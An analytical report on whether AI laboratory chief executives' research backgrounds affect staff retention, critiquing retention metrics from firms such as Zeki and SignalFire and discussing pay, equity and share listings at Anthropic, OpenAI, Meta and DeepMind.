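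*Inventor Chief Executive Officers and Firm Innovation* (Bostan and Mian, 2019) also found better results under inventors. Their firms produced more heavily cited patents and more patents that nobody cited, which Bostan and Mian take as a sign of tolerance for failure. A leader who backed only familiar ideas would probably have fewer of both. *The value of managerial ability and general ability for inventor CEOs* (2021) found that firms innovated more under inventors with higher general abilities but less under those with higher managerial ability. The finding on managerial ability is surprising and needs to be replicated before anyone uses it in recruiting.

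All these inventor studies rely heavily on patents. AI laboratories keep many of their best methods secret, so counting their patents would miss much of their important work.

### Competent supervisors and satisfied staff

*Boss Competence and Worker Well-being* (Artz, Goodall and Oswald, 2017) uses surveys of ordinary workers in the United States and Britain. It comes closer to measuring how employees feel about an expert boss, which none of the research above does.

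Their main American survey followed a group of young people and collected 27,537 sets of answers in five years between 1979 and 1988, many from the same people in different years. Respondents rated the statement "Your supervisor is competent in doing the job" from 1 ("not true at all") to 4 ("very true"). They also rated how much they liked their job from 1 to 4.

Across the whole sample, each one-point increase in a worker's rating of their supervisor was associated with about 0.3 points more job satisfaction. A cheerful person might give high marks to everything, so Artz and colleagues compared each person's answers with their own answers in other years, and the figure fell to about 0.2. When they kept only the years in which a person had the same employer and the same kind of work, 3,275 sets of answers remained and the figure fell to 0.121. Going from the lowest supervisor rating to the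 highest would add 3 × 0.121 = 0.36 points of satisfaction, roughly half a standard deviation.

Artz and colleagues say that only the supervision changes in this last comparison, but the survey can't establish that. A person's rating of their supervisor might rise because a better supervisor arrived, or because the work became more interesting and they credited the same supervisor for it. The researchers tried to control for passing moods by including how friendly people found their colleagues, which is a sensible but partial check. They acknowledge that supervisors were not randomly assigned, so the question of cause remains open.

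A British survey of 1,604 workers in 2000 asked whether "your supervisor could do your job if you were away" and whether the supervisor "knows their own job well". Neither question was specifically about technical skill. When Artz and colleagues analyzed the first question alone, each step up in the answer was associated with 0.13 points more satisfaction on a seven-point scale. When they analyzed both questions together, the first was associated with only 0.055 points and the second with 0.279, about five times as much. A chief executive's own job is mostly not research, so researchers might be happier under an excellent executive who can't train a model than under an excellent scientist who runs the company badly.

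In a laboratory with thousands of employees, most researchers report to a team leader and seldom deal with the chief executive, whose technical depth affects them mainly through the managers he or she appoints. The exceptions are the few who report directly to the chief executive, and they tend to be senior researchers.

Job satisfaction is also different from retention, since a satisfied researcher may still leave for a better offer and an unhappy one may stay until their shares vest. Other research does link low satisfaction to quitting, and Artz and colleagues mention similar results for the wish to quit, though they don't print them.

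### The research records of nine laboratory heads

| Head | Education | Experience of AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Doctorate on the physics of neural circuits | Researcher at Baidu and Google; led research at OpenAI when it built GPT-2 and GPT-3 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Left Stanford without a degree | None; founded a phone-app company and ran the start-up investor Y Combinator |
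| Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind | Doctorate in computer science, with LeCun as supervisor | Co-wrote DeepMind's papers on learning Atari games and generating speech |
| Alexandr Wang, Meta | Left MIT without a degree | Built a data company; one of many authors on a few papers about testing models |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Bachelor's degrees in physics and economics | None; an engineer and executive in other industries |
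| Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI | Left Oxford without a degree | Co-founded DeepMind and ran its applied work, but not as a researcher |
| Ilya Sutskever, Safe Superintelligence | Doctorate in computer science | Co-wrote the 2012 image-recognition paper that set off the deep-learning boom; chief scientist of OpenAI |
| Mira Murati, Thinking Machines Lab | Bachelor's degree in engineering | Managed research and product teams as OpenAI's technology chief |
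| Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Master's degree in engineering | Ran a hedge fund that traded by algorithm; co-author of DeepSeek's main papers |

Murati and Liang are hard to classify. Murati oversaw frontier models for years but was not known for research of her own, and being listed as a co-author on a company paper doesn't show how much of the work Liang did. Of the remaining chief executives, three have a substantial research record and four do not.

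Founders in the table are no more likely than appointees to be established researchers. Two of the six founders are, as is one of the three appointees. Most of the heads without that background have worked with a prominent scientist. Wang has Shengjia Zhao, Suleyman brought Karén Simonyan with him from Inflection as chief scientist, and Murati started her company with John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, in the same role. Amodei, who has a research career himself, also has a chief science officer, Jared Kaplan.

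LeCun has applied the same reasoning to himself. When he started a company after leaving Meta, he became executive chairman and made Alexandre LeBrun, an experienced entrepreneur, chief executive. LeCun said he was too disorganised and too old for the job.

### Altman and Wang

OpenAI's researchers, not Altman, worked out that language models improve as they get larger. Altman, who became chief executive in 2019, raised the money to act on this finding, beginning with $1 billion from Microsoft that year. This division of work also survived a change of chief scientist. Sutskever held the post when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Pachocki took over in May 2024, and a few months later the company released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI can still attract top researchers, as Noam Shazeer's move from Google showed.

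Altman's critics haven't emphasized his lack of research experience. The colleagues who helped remove him in 2023 complained mainly about his honesty and his management. Murati's objection to constantly changing priorities might reflect his unfamiliarity with how research works, but plenty of scientists also manage badly.

Altman's record is good evidence that a chief executive can delegate technical judgement successfully, but it does little to show that technical depth is useless. Greg Brockman, a gifted programmer, has been near the top of OpenAI for most of its history, and OpenAI hired several of the world's best researchers before Altman became chief executive. A laboratory that started with weaker scientists might have needed a chief executive with enough technical depth to recognise their shortcomings.

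LeCun made the opposite argument about Wang in the same *Financial Times* interview. He called Wang young and inexperienced, and said Wang had no experience of research or of what would be "attractive or repulsive to a researcher", but granted that he learned fast and knew what he didn't know. LeCun also objected to being managed, saying that nobody tells a researcher like him what to do, and predicted that more people would leave.

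LeCun knew the laboratory from the inside and understood better than most what drives researchers away. He also had reasons to be unhappy that had little to do with Wang's qualifications. Meta had put a man less than half his age above him and was spending heavily on language models, which he thinks are a dead end. A leader with a long list of publications who shared Zuckerberg's faith in language models might have annoyed him nearly as much.

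A detailed public reply from Wang is hard to find, but Meta's progress under him and its hiring from DeepMind are a partial answer. This evidence doesn't show whether researchers like working at Meta, since the pay may have attracted them, or how much Wang contributed compared with Zhao.

### What nine cases can show

The leading laboratories provide only weak evidence that a chief executive needs technical depth. Most people would probably name Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as the top three, and researchers run two of them. However, researchers run three of the nine laboratories overall, so a random choice of three would include at least two run by researchers about 23% of the time (19 of 84 possible combinations). If Safe Superintelligence, which is also run by a researcher, had OpenAI's place among the leaders, the figure would be about 1.2% (1 in 84). Even then, differences in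 money, age and access to chips could explain the pattern.

The evidence is mixed on whether a technical chief executive helps retention. Shazeer and John Jumper both left DeepMind while Demis Hassabis, a Nobel laureate, was its chief executive. Start-ups led by researchers have also lost co-founders. OpenAI has both lost and hired famous scientists under Altman.

A change of leader at one laboratory could reveal more about the effect of technical depth than a comparison between laboratories, if staff, money and strategy stayed much the same. Neither of the two most recent changes isolates that effect. At DeepMind, one accomplished researcher succeeded another, so technical depth hardly varied. When Wang arrived at Meta, Zuckerberg also changed the budget, the structure and much of the senior staff.

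## How retention is measured and what the figures show

Comparing a laboratory's retention under different leaders requires knowing how many researchers stayed under each. Companies rarely publish this, so most available figures come from firms that collect people's online career profiles. These firms use different measures, and a laboratory can do well on one and badly on another.

### Three measures

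*Cohort retention* is the share of people hired in one period who are still employed after a fixed time:

cohort retention = people still employed after the fixed time / people hired in the period

If a laboratory hires 200 people and 150 of them are still there two years after joining, its two-year retention is 75%.

The *attrition rate* compares a year's departures with the size of the staff:

attrition rate = departures in the year / headcount

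The headcount used to calculate attrition can be either the number of staff at the start of the year or the average over the year. The choice greatly affects the rate at a fast-growing company. A laboratory that starts with 1,000 people, loses 100 and ends with 2,500 has an attrition rate of 10% using opening headcount but 5.7% using the average. The rates calculated below use opening headcount.

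The *arrivals-to-departures ratio* ignores headcount altogether:

ratio = people hired / people who left over the same period

A cohort's two-year retention gives a rough yearly attrition rate. If the same fraction *a* of the remaining members leaves each year, then (1 − *a*)² of the original cohort is left after two years, so two-year retention of *R* gives *a* = 1 − √*R*. Two-year retention of 75%, for example, means losing about 13% a year.

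All three measures usually count resignations and dismissals together, because a career profile shows when a job ended but not why. A company that lays off a tenth of its staff looks the same as one where a tenth resign.

### How growth inflates the ratio

Suppose two laboratories each start the year with 1,000 people and lose 100 of them, or 10%. One grows by 150%, to 2,500 people, so it hires 1,500 people to grow and 100 to replace those who left. Its ratio of hires to departures is 16 to 1. The other grows by 27%, to 1,270 people, so it hires 370 and its ratio is 3.7 to 1. The ratio makes the first laboratory look about four times better at keeping its staff, even though people were equally likely to leave both.

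A little algebra removes the effect of growth. A laboratory's growth is its arrivals minus its departures, divided by its opening headcount. Arrivals equal the ratio times departures, so

growth = (ratio − 1) × departures / opening headcount = (ratio − 1) × attrition

and therefore

attrition = growth / (ratio − 1).

In the example, 150% / 15 and 27% / 2.7 both equal 10%. A laboratory that has stopped growing has a ratio of 1 no matter how few people leave.

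### Zeki's study of ten companies

Zeki Data, a British company that analyses the market for technical talent, tracked 20,900 people at ten companies, using public information compiled in August 2026. It counted research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and "members of technical staff". It left out managers, executives, interns, and people in customer-facing or non-technical jobs. Zeki gave the study exclusively to Nolan, who warns that it may undercount people in the roles it covers.

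In 2025, Zeki found, Anthropic hired 22 people for each one who left, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. Zeki also estimated that since 2022 the research and engineering staff had grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind. These figures give attrition rates of

Anthropic: 152% / (22 − 1) ≈ 7%

OpenAI: 97% / (5.7 − 1) ≈ 21%.

By this estimate OpenAI lost people at nearly three times Anthropic's rate, a somewhat smaller gap than the ratios suggest.

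The calculation is imprecise because the growth rates are averages since 2022, while the ratios are for 2025 alone. If Anthropic's technical staff grew by 100% in 2025, its attrition was about 5%, and if they grew by 200%, it was 9.5%. If OpenAI's technical staff grew by 60%, its attrition was 13%. It would match Anthropic's 7% only if OpenAI's staff grew by 34% that year, about a third of its average pace. Anthropic therefore probably lost a smaller share of its technical staff than OpenAI did, but the exact percentages are unreliable.

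Anthropic's headcount grew 152% in a year, so about 60% of its staff at the end of that year had joined during it. Its attrition rate therefore mostly reflects how often new staff leave, and is a poor guide to whether they will stay for five years.

#### Google DeepMind's fall

Zeki found that DeepMind made about 12 hires for each departure in the second quarter of 2023 but only about two in the third quarter of 2026.

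The ratio could have fallen without people becoming more likely to leave. If DeepMind's attrition stayed at 10% a year, a ratio of 12 would mean that its headcount was growing by 110% a year in 2023, and a ratio of 2 would mean that it was growing by 10% a year in 2026. Slower hiring would then explain the whole change. If headcount instead grew by a steady 27% a year, attrition would have risen from 2.5% to 27% a year. The truth is presumably between these two cases, but locating it would require DeepMind's growth in each of those quarters.

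The early ratio may also be too high. Many Google Brain researchers will have changed the employer on their profiles from Google to Google DeepMind after the April 2023 merger, and Zeki may have counted some of them as arrivals. The later ratio may be based on an incomplete quarter, because Zeki compiled its data in August 2026, before the third quarter had finished.

Of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta, 14% to OpenAI and the other 40% elsewhere, including to start-ups. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and advanced-engineering hires in a region covering Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%, with Mistral and Anthropic gaining the most. This share measures recruitment, not retention, and would fall whenever a competitor opened a large office in London or Paris.

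Zeki also reported that DeepMind had a net loss of specialists in language models and multimodal systems, because they made up 19.2% of the people leaving and only 15.6% of those joining. This seems to be a mistake, or at least a confusing use of "net loss". DeepMind had two arrivals for each departure, so for every 100 people who left, it would have lost about 19 of these specialists and hired about 31. Their number therefore probably grew, though their share of the staff may have fallen.

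### SignalFire's two-year retention figures

SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that maintains a large database of career profiles, published the best-known retention figures in May 2025. It put two-year retention at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. These figures cover people who had joined by about the spring of 2023.

SignalFire looked at employees hired at least two years earlier and counted those still at the company at the end of their second year. Press accounts disagree about who these employees were. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* put their hiring between 2021 and early 2023, which fits SignalFire's definition, although SignalFire gave no starting date for the hiring. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, described them as employees "hired over the last two years".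 That can't be right, because someone hired six months ago hasn't had two years in which to stay or leave.

| Laboratory | Two-year retention (SignalFire) | Equivalent loss per year | Hires per leaver, 2025 (Zeki) | Attrition implied by Zeki's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 | 7% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | No 2025 figure; about 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | Unclear |
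| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 | 21% |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 20% | 3 | Unclear |

SignalFire and Zeki covered different years and different kinds of staff, so their rough agreement about Anthropic and OpenAI is mildly reassuring. But both probably rely on many of the same profiles, so any errors in those profiles would affect both.

The two-percentage-point gap between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to mean anything. Press reports put Anthropic's staff at around 160 in mid-2023, and two percent of that is about three people.

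Meta's figure isn't really comparable with the others. SignalFire took its data from the networking site LinkedIn, which doesn't list Meta's AI laboratory separately, so the 64% covers the whole company, including advertising sales staff. Many of the 36% who left may also have been laid off, because Meta cut about 21,000 jobs between November 2022 and the spring of 2023, when many people in this cohort would have been in their first or second year.

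These figures can't show whether founders retain people better than appointed executives, because founders ran all four organisations at the time (Demis Hassabis was still DeepMind's chief executive). They are a little more useful for judging whether a leader's technical depth affects retention. Researchers ran the two laboratories with the highest retention, Anthropic and DeepMind, while people without a research background ran OpenAI and Meta. But with four cases, the two laboratories run by researchers would rank highest by chance one time in six, and excluding Meta leaves only three cases.

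#### Flows between pairs of laboratories

SignalFire also reported that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. The ratio for DeepMind was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour.

If SignalFire's ratios compare the number of people who moved in each direction, they partly reflect the laboratories' sizes. Suppose one laboratory has 1,000 engineers, another has 250, and each engineer has a 2% chance of moving to the other laboratory in a year. On average, twenty people would move from the large laboratory to the small one and five would move the other way, a ratio of 4 to 1, even though engineers at both are equally likely to switch. SignalFire's phrase "more likely" suggests that it may have adjusted for size, but its report doesn't explain the calculation or give the number of moves. SignalFire did concede that some of the imbalance was expected,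 since Anthropic was the "hot new startup" and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team.

Even so, size alone is unlikely to explain a ratio of 11 to 1. Engineers who moved between these three companies before mid-2025 do seem to have preferred Anthropic, though that may have changed since. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that companies' positions were less stable in the market for AI workers than in the market for other workers. They ranked American companies from 2010 to 2022 by how central they were to the movement of AI workers. On average, 72.6% of the companies in the top tenth were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% when the ranking was based on workers in other fields.

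#### A ratio that doesn't add up

Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) reported that, in SignalFire's August 2025 data, two engineers had joined Meta over the past year for each one who left, which made it "Best in Show" among the technology giants. Three months earlier, Meta had ranked last of four on two-year retention. Semafor left out Anthropic and OpenAI because their small staffs and short histories made their retention hard to assess. OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* noted that SignalFire cautioned against expecting Meta and Google to grow as fast as younger companies.

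The *Wall Street Journal* reported figures for the start-ups. Tech Today's *SignalFire*, an automated summary and therefore a weak source, gives the ratios as 2.68 for Anthropic, 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google. Zeki's ratio for Anthropic is about eight times as high.

Zeki's ratio looks much closer to the truth than SignalFire's 2.68. SignalFire's retention figure implies that Anthropic lost about 11% of its people a year. With a ratio of 2.68, the formula gives growth of 11% × 1.68, or about 18% a year, whereas Zeki estimates 152%. If Anthropic did grow by 152%, a ratio of 2.68 would mean that it lost 90% of the staff it had at the start of each year. Neither result is credible, so either 2.68 measures something other than hires per leaver or the profiles missed most of the new hires.

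#### SignalFire's interests

SignalFire manages about $3 billion and invests in young companies that apply AI, so it might profit from publishing favorable figures about a laboratory it partly owned. Its publicity lists notable investments such as Grammarly and Frame.io but no frontier laboratory, though the list is partial and SignalFire could hold a smaller stake in one. The firm says it invests in companies from their earliest funding through their second major round (Series B), a stage Anthropic had passed before SignalFire published these figures.

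SignalFire seems more likely to have a friendly relationship with Anthropic than a financial one. Its *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025) placed Anthropic "in a league of its own" and stated that 88% of people offered technical jobs there accepted. Public profiles don't show the offers people turned down, so this number probably came from Anthropic or somebody close to its recruiting. SignalFire was promoting Anthropic as a model as well as measuring its retention, though that doesn't make the 80% figure wrong.

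The newer edition, SignalFire (2026), published in June, contains no retention figures for individual laboratories, so people still quote the 2025 numbers. It does report that about 9% of engineers leave each year at 12 large technology companies, including Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. If Zeki's figures are right, Anthropic's 7% departure rate is good but not extraordinary, and OpenAI's technical staff left at more than twice the usual rate for engineers.

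### What public profiles miss

Researchers have to infer job moves from what people write about themselves. Li and colleagues searched the job titles and descriptions in about 535 million employment records for words related to AI, then counted a move whenever someone's next job was at a company with a different ultimate parent. They dated each move by the year the new job began.

OpenAI and Anthropic call most of their technical people "member of technical staff", so a search for AI terms would miss anyone who didn't add a description. Counting staff by ultimate parent company also hides transfers between DeepMind and the rest of Google, while treating DeepMind as a separate employer, as SignalFire did, counts those transfers as departures even though the person still works for Alphabet.

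Dating a move by the start of the next job makes some departures appear late. Nolan's 2025 article cites reports that DeepMind held some researchers to paid non-compete clauses of six to twelve months. Someone who stopped work there in the summer of 2025 might not have started a new job until 2026. People who leave without a new job to announce may not update their profiles for months, and others never had a profile. Most of these errors lead to undercounting departures, possibly more at DeepMind than at a laboratory without such clauses.

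### What company filings add

A company knows exactly who has left and when, so its own records would be far better than anything SignalFire or Zeki could assemble. American securities rules require a listed company to describe its workforce where that matters to investors, but let it decide whether to include an attrition rate. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft also report on their businesses as a whole, so a published rate would reveal little about a laboratory of a few thousand people within a workforce many times larger.

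EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, based on the company's registration filing. At that size, each percentage point of annual attrition is about 53 people. If the 7% rate estimated for technical staff in 2025 applied to the whole company, roughly 370 people would leave over the next year, about one a day, and the news would cover very few of these departures.

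Anthropic warned investors that it is "highly dependent" on its co-founders, senior managers and key technical employees, according to Human Resources Director's *Anthropic IPO filing flags talent and AI vendor risks for HR leaders* (2026). Companies routinely include such warnings when they sell shares, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one doesn't show that Anthropic expects anybody to leave. But these are the people whose retention matters most, and a retention figure for the whole staff wouldn't reveal much about them.

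### Why averages hide senior researchers

A laboratory's overall attrition rate may barely change even when it loses many of its most important people. Consider a hypothetical laboratory with 3,000 technical staff, 60 of them senior researchers. In an ordinary year 7% of each group leaves, which is 210 people in total, about four of them senior. If 20 senior researchers leave the next year and departures among other staff stay the same, total departures rise to 226. The attrition rate rises only from 7.0% to 7.5%, although the laboratory has lost a third of its senior researchers.

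Senior researchers make up an even smaller share of the people counted in company-wide figures, such as SignalFire's retention rates. SignalFire found in 2026 that recruiting, human resources, finance and legal staff together made up about 17% of employees at six frontier laboratories, and that sales and marketing teams were also growing. At the large technology companies, about 13% of people in sales and design leave each year, compared with 9% of engineers. If the laboratories follow the same pattern, their average attrition will rise as they hire more salespeople, even if every researcher stays.

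The mix of junior and senior staff has only a small effect on the average departure rate. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that the junior share of its technical departments had fallen from 21% to 14% since early 2025, as AI agents took on more hours of work. If junior staff left at 15% a year and everyone else at 8% (invented figures), this change would lower the average from 9.5% to 9.0%, too little to explain the differences between laboratories.

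Zeki avoids the problem with salespeople by counting only research and engineering roles, but it also excludes managers and executives. Many senior researchers manage a team, and a chief scientist such as Jeff Dean is an executive. The exclusion probably affects some laboratories more than others. Someone who directs a large project at Anthropic may have the title "member of technical staff" and be counted, while someone with the same job at Google may have a manager's title and be excluded. Zeki's ratios of 22 to 1 and 2 to 1 may both fail to reflect what the most sought-after people did.

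### Lists of announced moves

Another way to measure retention is to list the senior people who have moved, as reporters often do. In June 2026, after two famous researchers had left Google within days of each other, Axios concluded that the exchange of researchers between labs was hurting Google the most.

Such lists vary a lot depending on who compiles them and how, enough to change which laboratories appear to be gaining or losing people. Keenable, an automated research tool, produced several lists of publicly reported moves between frontier laboratories. Its *Half of all frontier-lab moves ended at Meta* (2026) found 51 moves between January 2025 and 27 August 2026, with OpenAI losing the most people. *The talent war runs one way* (2026) covered the same period but found only 14, with people leaving the big laboratories for OpenAI and Anthropic. Less than a week later, *Google DeepMind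 is the biggest donor in the frontier talent shuffle* (2026) found 36 moves, half of them out of DeepMind.

Even the longest list, which records 51 moves over 20 months, contains very few of the people who moved. If a tenth of the 20,900 people in Zeki's study left their employer each year, there would be about 3,500 departures in that time.

Lists of publicly reported moves are not a random sample. Reporters cover a Nobel laureate's move because readers know the name, while an engineer who spent three years keeping training runs stable can leave without anyone outside noticing. Employers have reason to publicise impressive hires but not losses. A move to a rival is also more newsworthy than a move to a university or a year off. Laboratories that employ many famous people will therefore seem to lose the most. Researchers who stay go unreported, so a list provides no denominator for calculating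 a retention rate.

A fairer method is to fix the names in advance, for example by taking everyone who worked on a certain project, and check years later how many are still there. Zeki did this for DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 paper, published in July 2021. Of the 29 named authors it counted, 13 (45%) had left by August 2026, which corresponds to losing about 11% a year. Nolan describes these losses as heavy, but SignalFire's retention figure implies almost the same annual rate, 12%, for DeepMind employees in their first two years at the company.

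The scientists behind DeepMind's most celebrated work don't seem to have left any faster than its new recruits. But departures have sped up recently, which the average doesn't show. John Jumper and at least two of his co-authors left in June 2026 alone. With only 29 people, each departure changes the five-year figure by more than three percentage points. Doing the same count for OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Meta's main papers from the same year as DeepMind's would show whether 45% is high for a team that rivals want to hire.

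## Pay, equity, computing power and research freedom

Researchers may stay at a laboratory because they trust its chief executive, because its shares are rising, because their contracts make leaving slow, or because no rival can offer them as many chips. Anyone who credits a leader with high retention has to rule out the other explanations, which is difficult partly because leaders influence most of them.

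### How equity keeps people in their jobs

Technology companies generally pay a cash salary plus equity that vests over time, as Lessin explains in *Why Tech Comp is Broken and Ideas To Fix It*. Early employees usually get options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Later ones get restricted stock units, which are promises of shares. Vesting means employees earn the equity in instalments and lose any unvested part when they leave. If $8 million of shares vest evenly over four years, an employee who leaves after three keeps $6 million and loses $2 million.

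At many companies, no equity vests until an employee's first anniversary, a rule known as a cliff. OpenAI shortened this cliff to six months in April 2025 and dropped it that December, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. New hires now risk less by joining OpenAI, but they also lose less if they leave after a few weeks.

A retention grant is an extra award to a current employee, usually on condition that they stay for a set time. The Verge reported that in August 2025, after Meta had hired several OpenAI researchers, OpenAI promised about 1,000 research and engineering staff special payments spread over two years. Such a grant can delay a departure without changing the employee's opinion of the company. Attrition would then look low for two years, regardless of who led the company, and might jump when the payments ended.

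Shares in a private company are hard to sell. An employee who leaves with vested options often has about 90 days to buy the shares and may owe tax on them, without being able to sell any to cover the bill. Some people stay because they can't afford to leave.

Companies can ease this by arranging a tender offer, in which outside investors buy shares from staff. 虎嗅网's *IPO暴富之后，ANT员工居然不花钱？* (2026), a Chinese article about newly rich AI workers, describes OpenAI's sale of October 2025, in which more than 600 current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, an average of about $11 million each. Such a sale could help retention, because an engineer who can buy a house without changing jobs has one less reason to leave, or hurt it, because $11 million is enough to live on after quitting.

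### What it costs to turn down an offer

Suppose a researcher earns $0.5 million a year and has unvested equity that is worth $12 million at today's share price and will vest over the next three years. A rival offers her $30 million in total for the same three years. Her vested shares don't affect the comparison, because she keeps them either way.

If the share price ends up at *g* times its present level, and she holds her shares until then, staying pays 12*g* + 1.5 million dollars. The cost of staying is therefore

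30 − (12*g* + 1.5) = 28.5 − 12*g*.

| What she expects the shares to do | Pay if she stays | Cost of staying | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay flat (*g* = 1) | $13.5 million | $16.5 million | $5.5 million |
| Double (*g* = 2) | $25.5 million | $4.5 million | $1.5 million |
| Triple (*g* = 3) | $37.5 million | None; she gains $7.5 million | None; she gains $2.5 million |

An outsider sees only that she turned down $30 million. If she expected the price to stay flat, something about the laboratory must be worth at least $5.5 million a year to her, and loyalty to its leaders might be part of it. If she expected the price to double, it need only be worth $1.5 million a year. Above *g* = 2.375, she would make more money by staying, even if she disliked the chief executive.

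But her expectations may depend on the chief executive. A researcher who thinks the chief executive is brilliant will probably also expect the company's shares to do well, so a study that adjusted for expected pay would remove part of the effect of leadership. The example also treats the rival's $30 million as certain, but much of a real offer would be in the rival's shares, and she would have to estimate their value too.

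Many of Anthropic's employees seem to have expected something closer to the lower rows of the table than to the top one, so their decision to stay is weak evidence of devotion. In February, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that the company was arranging for staff to sell shares. Investors wanted to buy $6 billion's worth but couldn't get that much, because employees were holding on to their shares ahead of the listing, according to a later Bloomberg story that Ben's Bites summarised. At November's listing price of $83 a share, the company's 13.4 billion shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, roughly three times the valuation in the sale. New shares issued in the meantime would have made the gain per share somewhat smaller.

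### Meta's offers and Anthropic's refusal to match them

In the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg began recruiting researchers from other companies for Meta's new laboratory. Sam Altman said that Meta had offered members of his team signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating, and that such sums were for a few leadership roles and weren't simply paid on arrival. The *New York Times* reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years and accepted after Meta raised the offer to about $250 million. These figures come from unnamed sources or from a competitor, and they may be the maximum value of a package, including money that depends on conditions the recruit might not meet.

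At least seven people from OpenAI had accepted offers by early August, according to Fortune (2025). Dario Amodei told all Anthropic staff on Slack that the company would not compromise its pay principles to answer outside offers, according to *‘We Don’t Negotiate’* (Shibu, 2025). Anthropic assigns each new employee to a level and doesn't negotiate it, "because we think it's unfair", he said in an interview quoted by Fortune. In the same interview, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he objected to paying one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg had happened to pick that person's name.

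Refusing to match outside offers also has a practical advantage, because matching them encourages staff to seek more. Matching the offer in the example would cost $16.5 million if the share price stayed flat, and treating 100 equally good researchers the same way would cost $1.65 billion. Refusing is much cheaper, as long as few people leave.

Amodei said that many employees had turned Meta down, some without even talking to Zuckerberg. According to The Decoder, he argued that Meta was "trying to buy something that cannot be bought", namely alignment with the mission. That may be true, but staying was also a good investment for some of them. Anthropic was then close to raising money at a valuation of $170 billion, and its value at the listing price 16 months later was about six and a half times that. Even if newly issued shares had halved everyone's portion of the company, an employee's shares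 would have more than tripled in price, well above the increase needed for staying to pay better than the $30 million offer. Nobody could have been sure of this in 2025, and an offer of $100 million or more would have been much harder to beat.

Outsiders drew conflicting conclusions from researchers' refusals of Meta's offers. In June 2025 Deedy Das, a venture capitalist at Menlo Ventures, wrote that Meta was offering AI researchers more than $2 million a year and still losing them to OpenAI and Anthropic. He had heard of about three cases that week. Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff* credited Anthropic's culture but also assumed the company paid at least as much as its rivals and probably more. Three secondhand cases are too few to settle the matter, and Das had a reason to spread flattering stories about Anthropic because Menlo is a major investor in it.

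Anthropic treats its staff equally, and it also pays them well. By November 2026, each employee cost the company more than $100,000 a month, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026). A source told Axios that Amodei has said privately that he worries about new people coming for the money and not the mission. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic asks candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. The question probably screens out few people who come for the money, since candidates know which answer the company wants, and some already pay coaches a few thousand dollars to prepare them for interviews.

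Axios also found that some researchers think they have only a few years to earn this much, because AI systems may take over more of the work of building new models. Researchers who believe this have good reason to accept a large sum now, however much they like their current laboratory.

### Andrew Tulloch's year at Meta

Andrew Tulloch spent 11 years at Meta, moved to OpenAI in 2023 and then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab with Mira Murati. Zuckerberg wanted him back, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Meta's package could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years if every bonus and share award paid out in full. A Meta spokesman called the figure "inaccurate and ridiculous", according to TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta's star AI recruit, is leaving*. Tulloch said no at first but joined Meta in October, on terms that nobody has disclosed. Evensen's *Andrew Tulloch* reported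 that Thinking Machines said he was leaving "for personal reasons".

Andrew Tulloch was at Meta for less than a year. Albergotti (2026) broke the news of his departure on 9 September in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*. He said that Tulloch had delayed his exit until the company launched its Muse models and assistant, which it did the day before. The *Journal* then reported that Tulloch was going to Anthropic. Neither company had confirmed this when TNW covered the story, and nobody had reported his reasons.

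If a six-year package vested evenly, leaving after 11 months would mean giving up about 85% of it, whatever its size. But Tulloch may also have had a financial reason to join Anthropic, which was about to list its shares, and a new employer can compensate a recruit for some of the equity left behind. His exit is therefore weaker evidence than people have assumed that money can't hold a researcher. It is also weak evidence about Alexandr Wang, who ran the laboratory Tulloch left, because Tulloch hasn't said what he thought of him.

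### What happens when a laboratory lists its shares

Anthropic's listing made a large number of researchers rich at once. Its roughly 5,300 employees held equity worth a combined $232 billion, according to *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026). That averages about $44 million each. The typical employee must have much less, because *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over* (Fore, 2026) reported that at least 400 early hires were due to have $100 million or more. About 400 current and former SpaceX employees passed $100 million when that company listed, according to Fortune.

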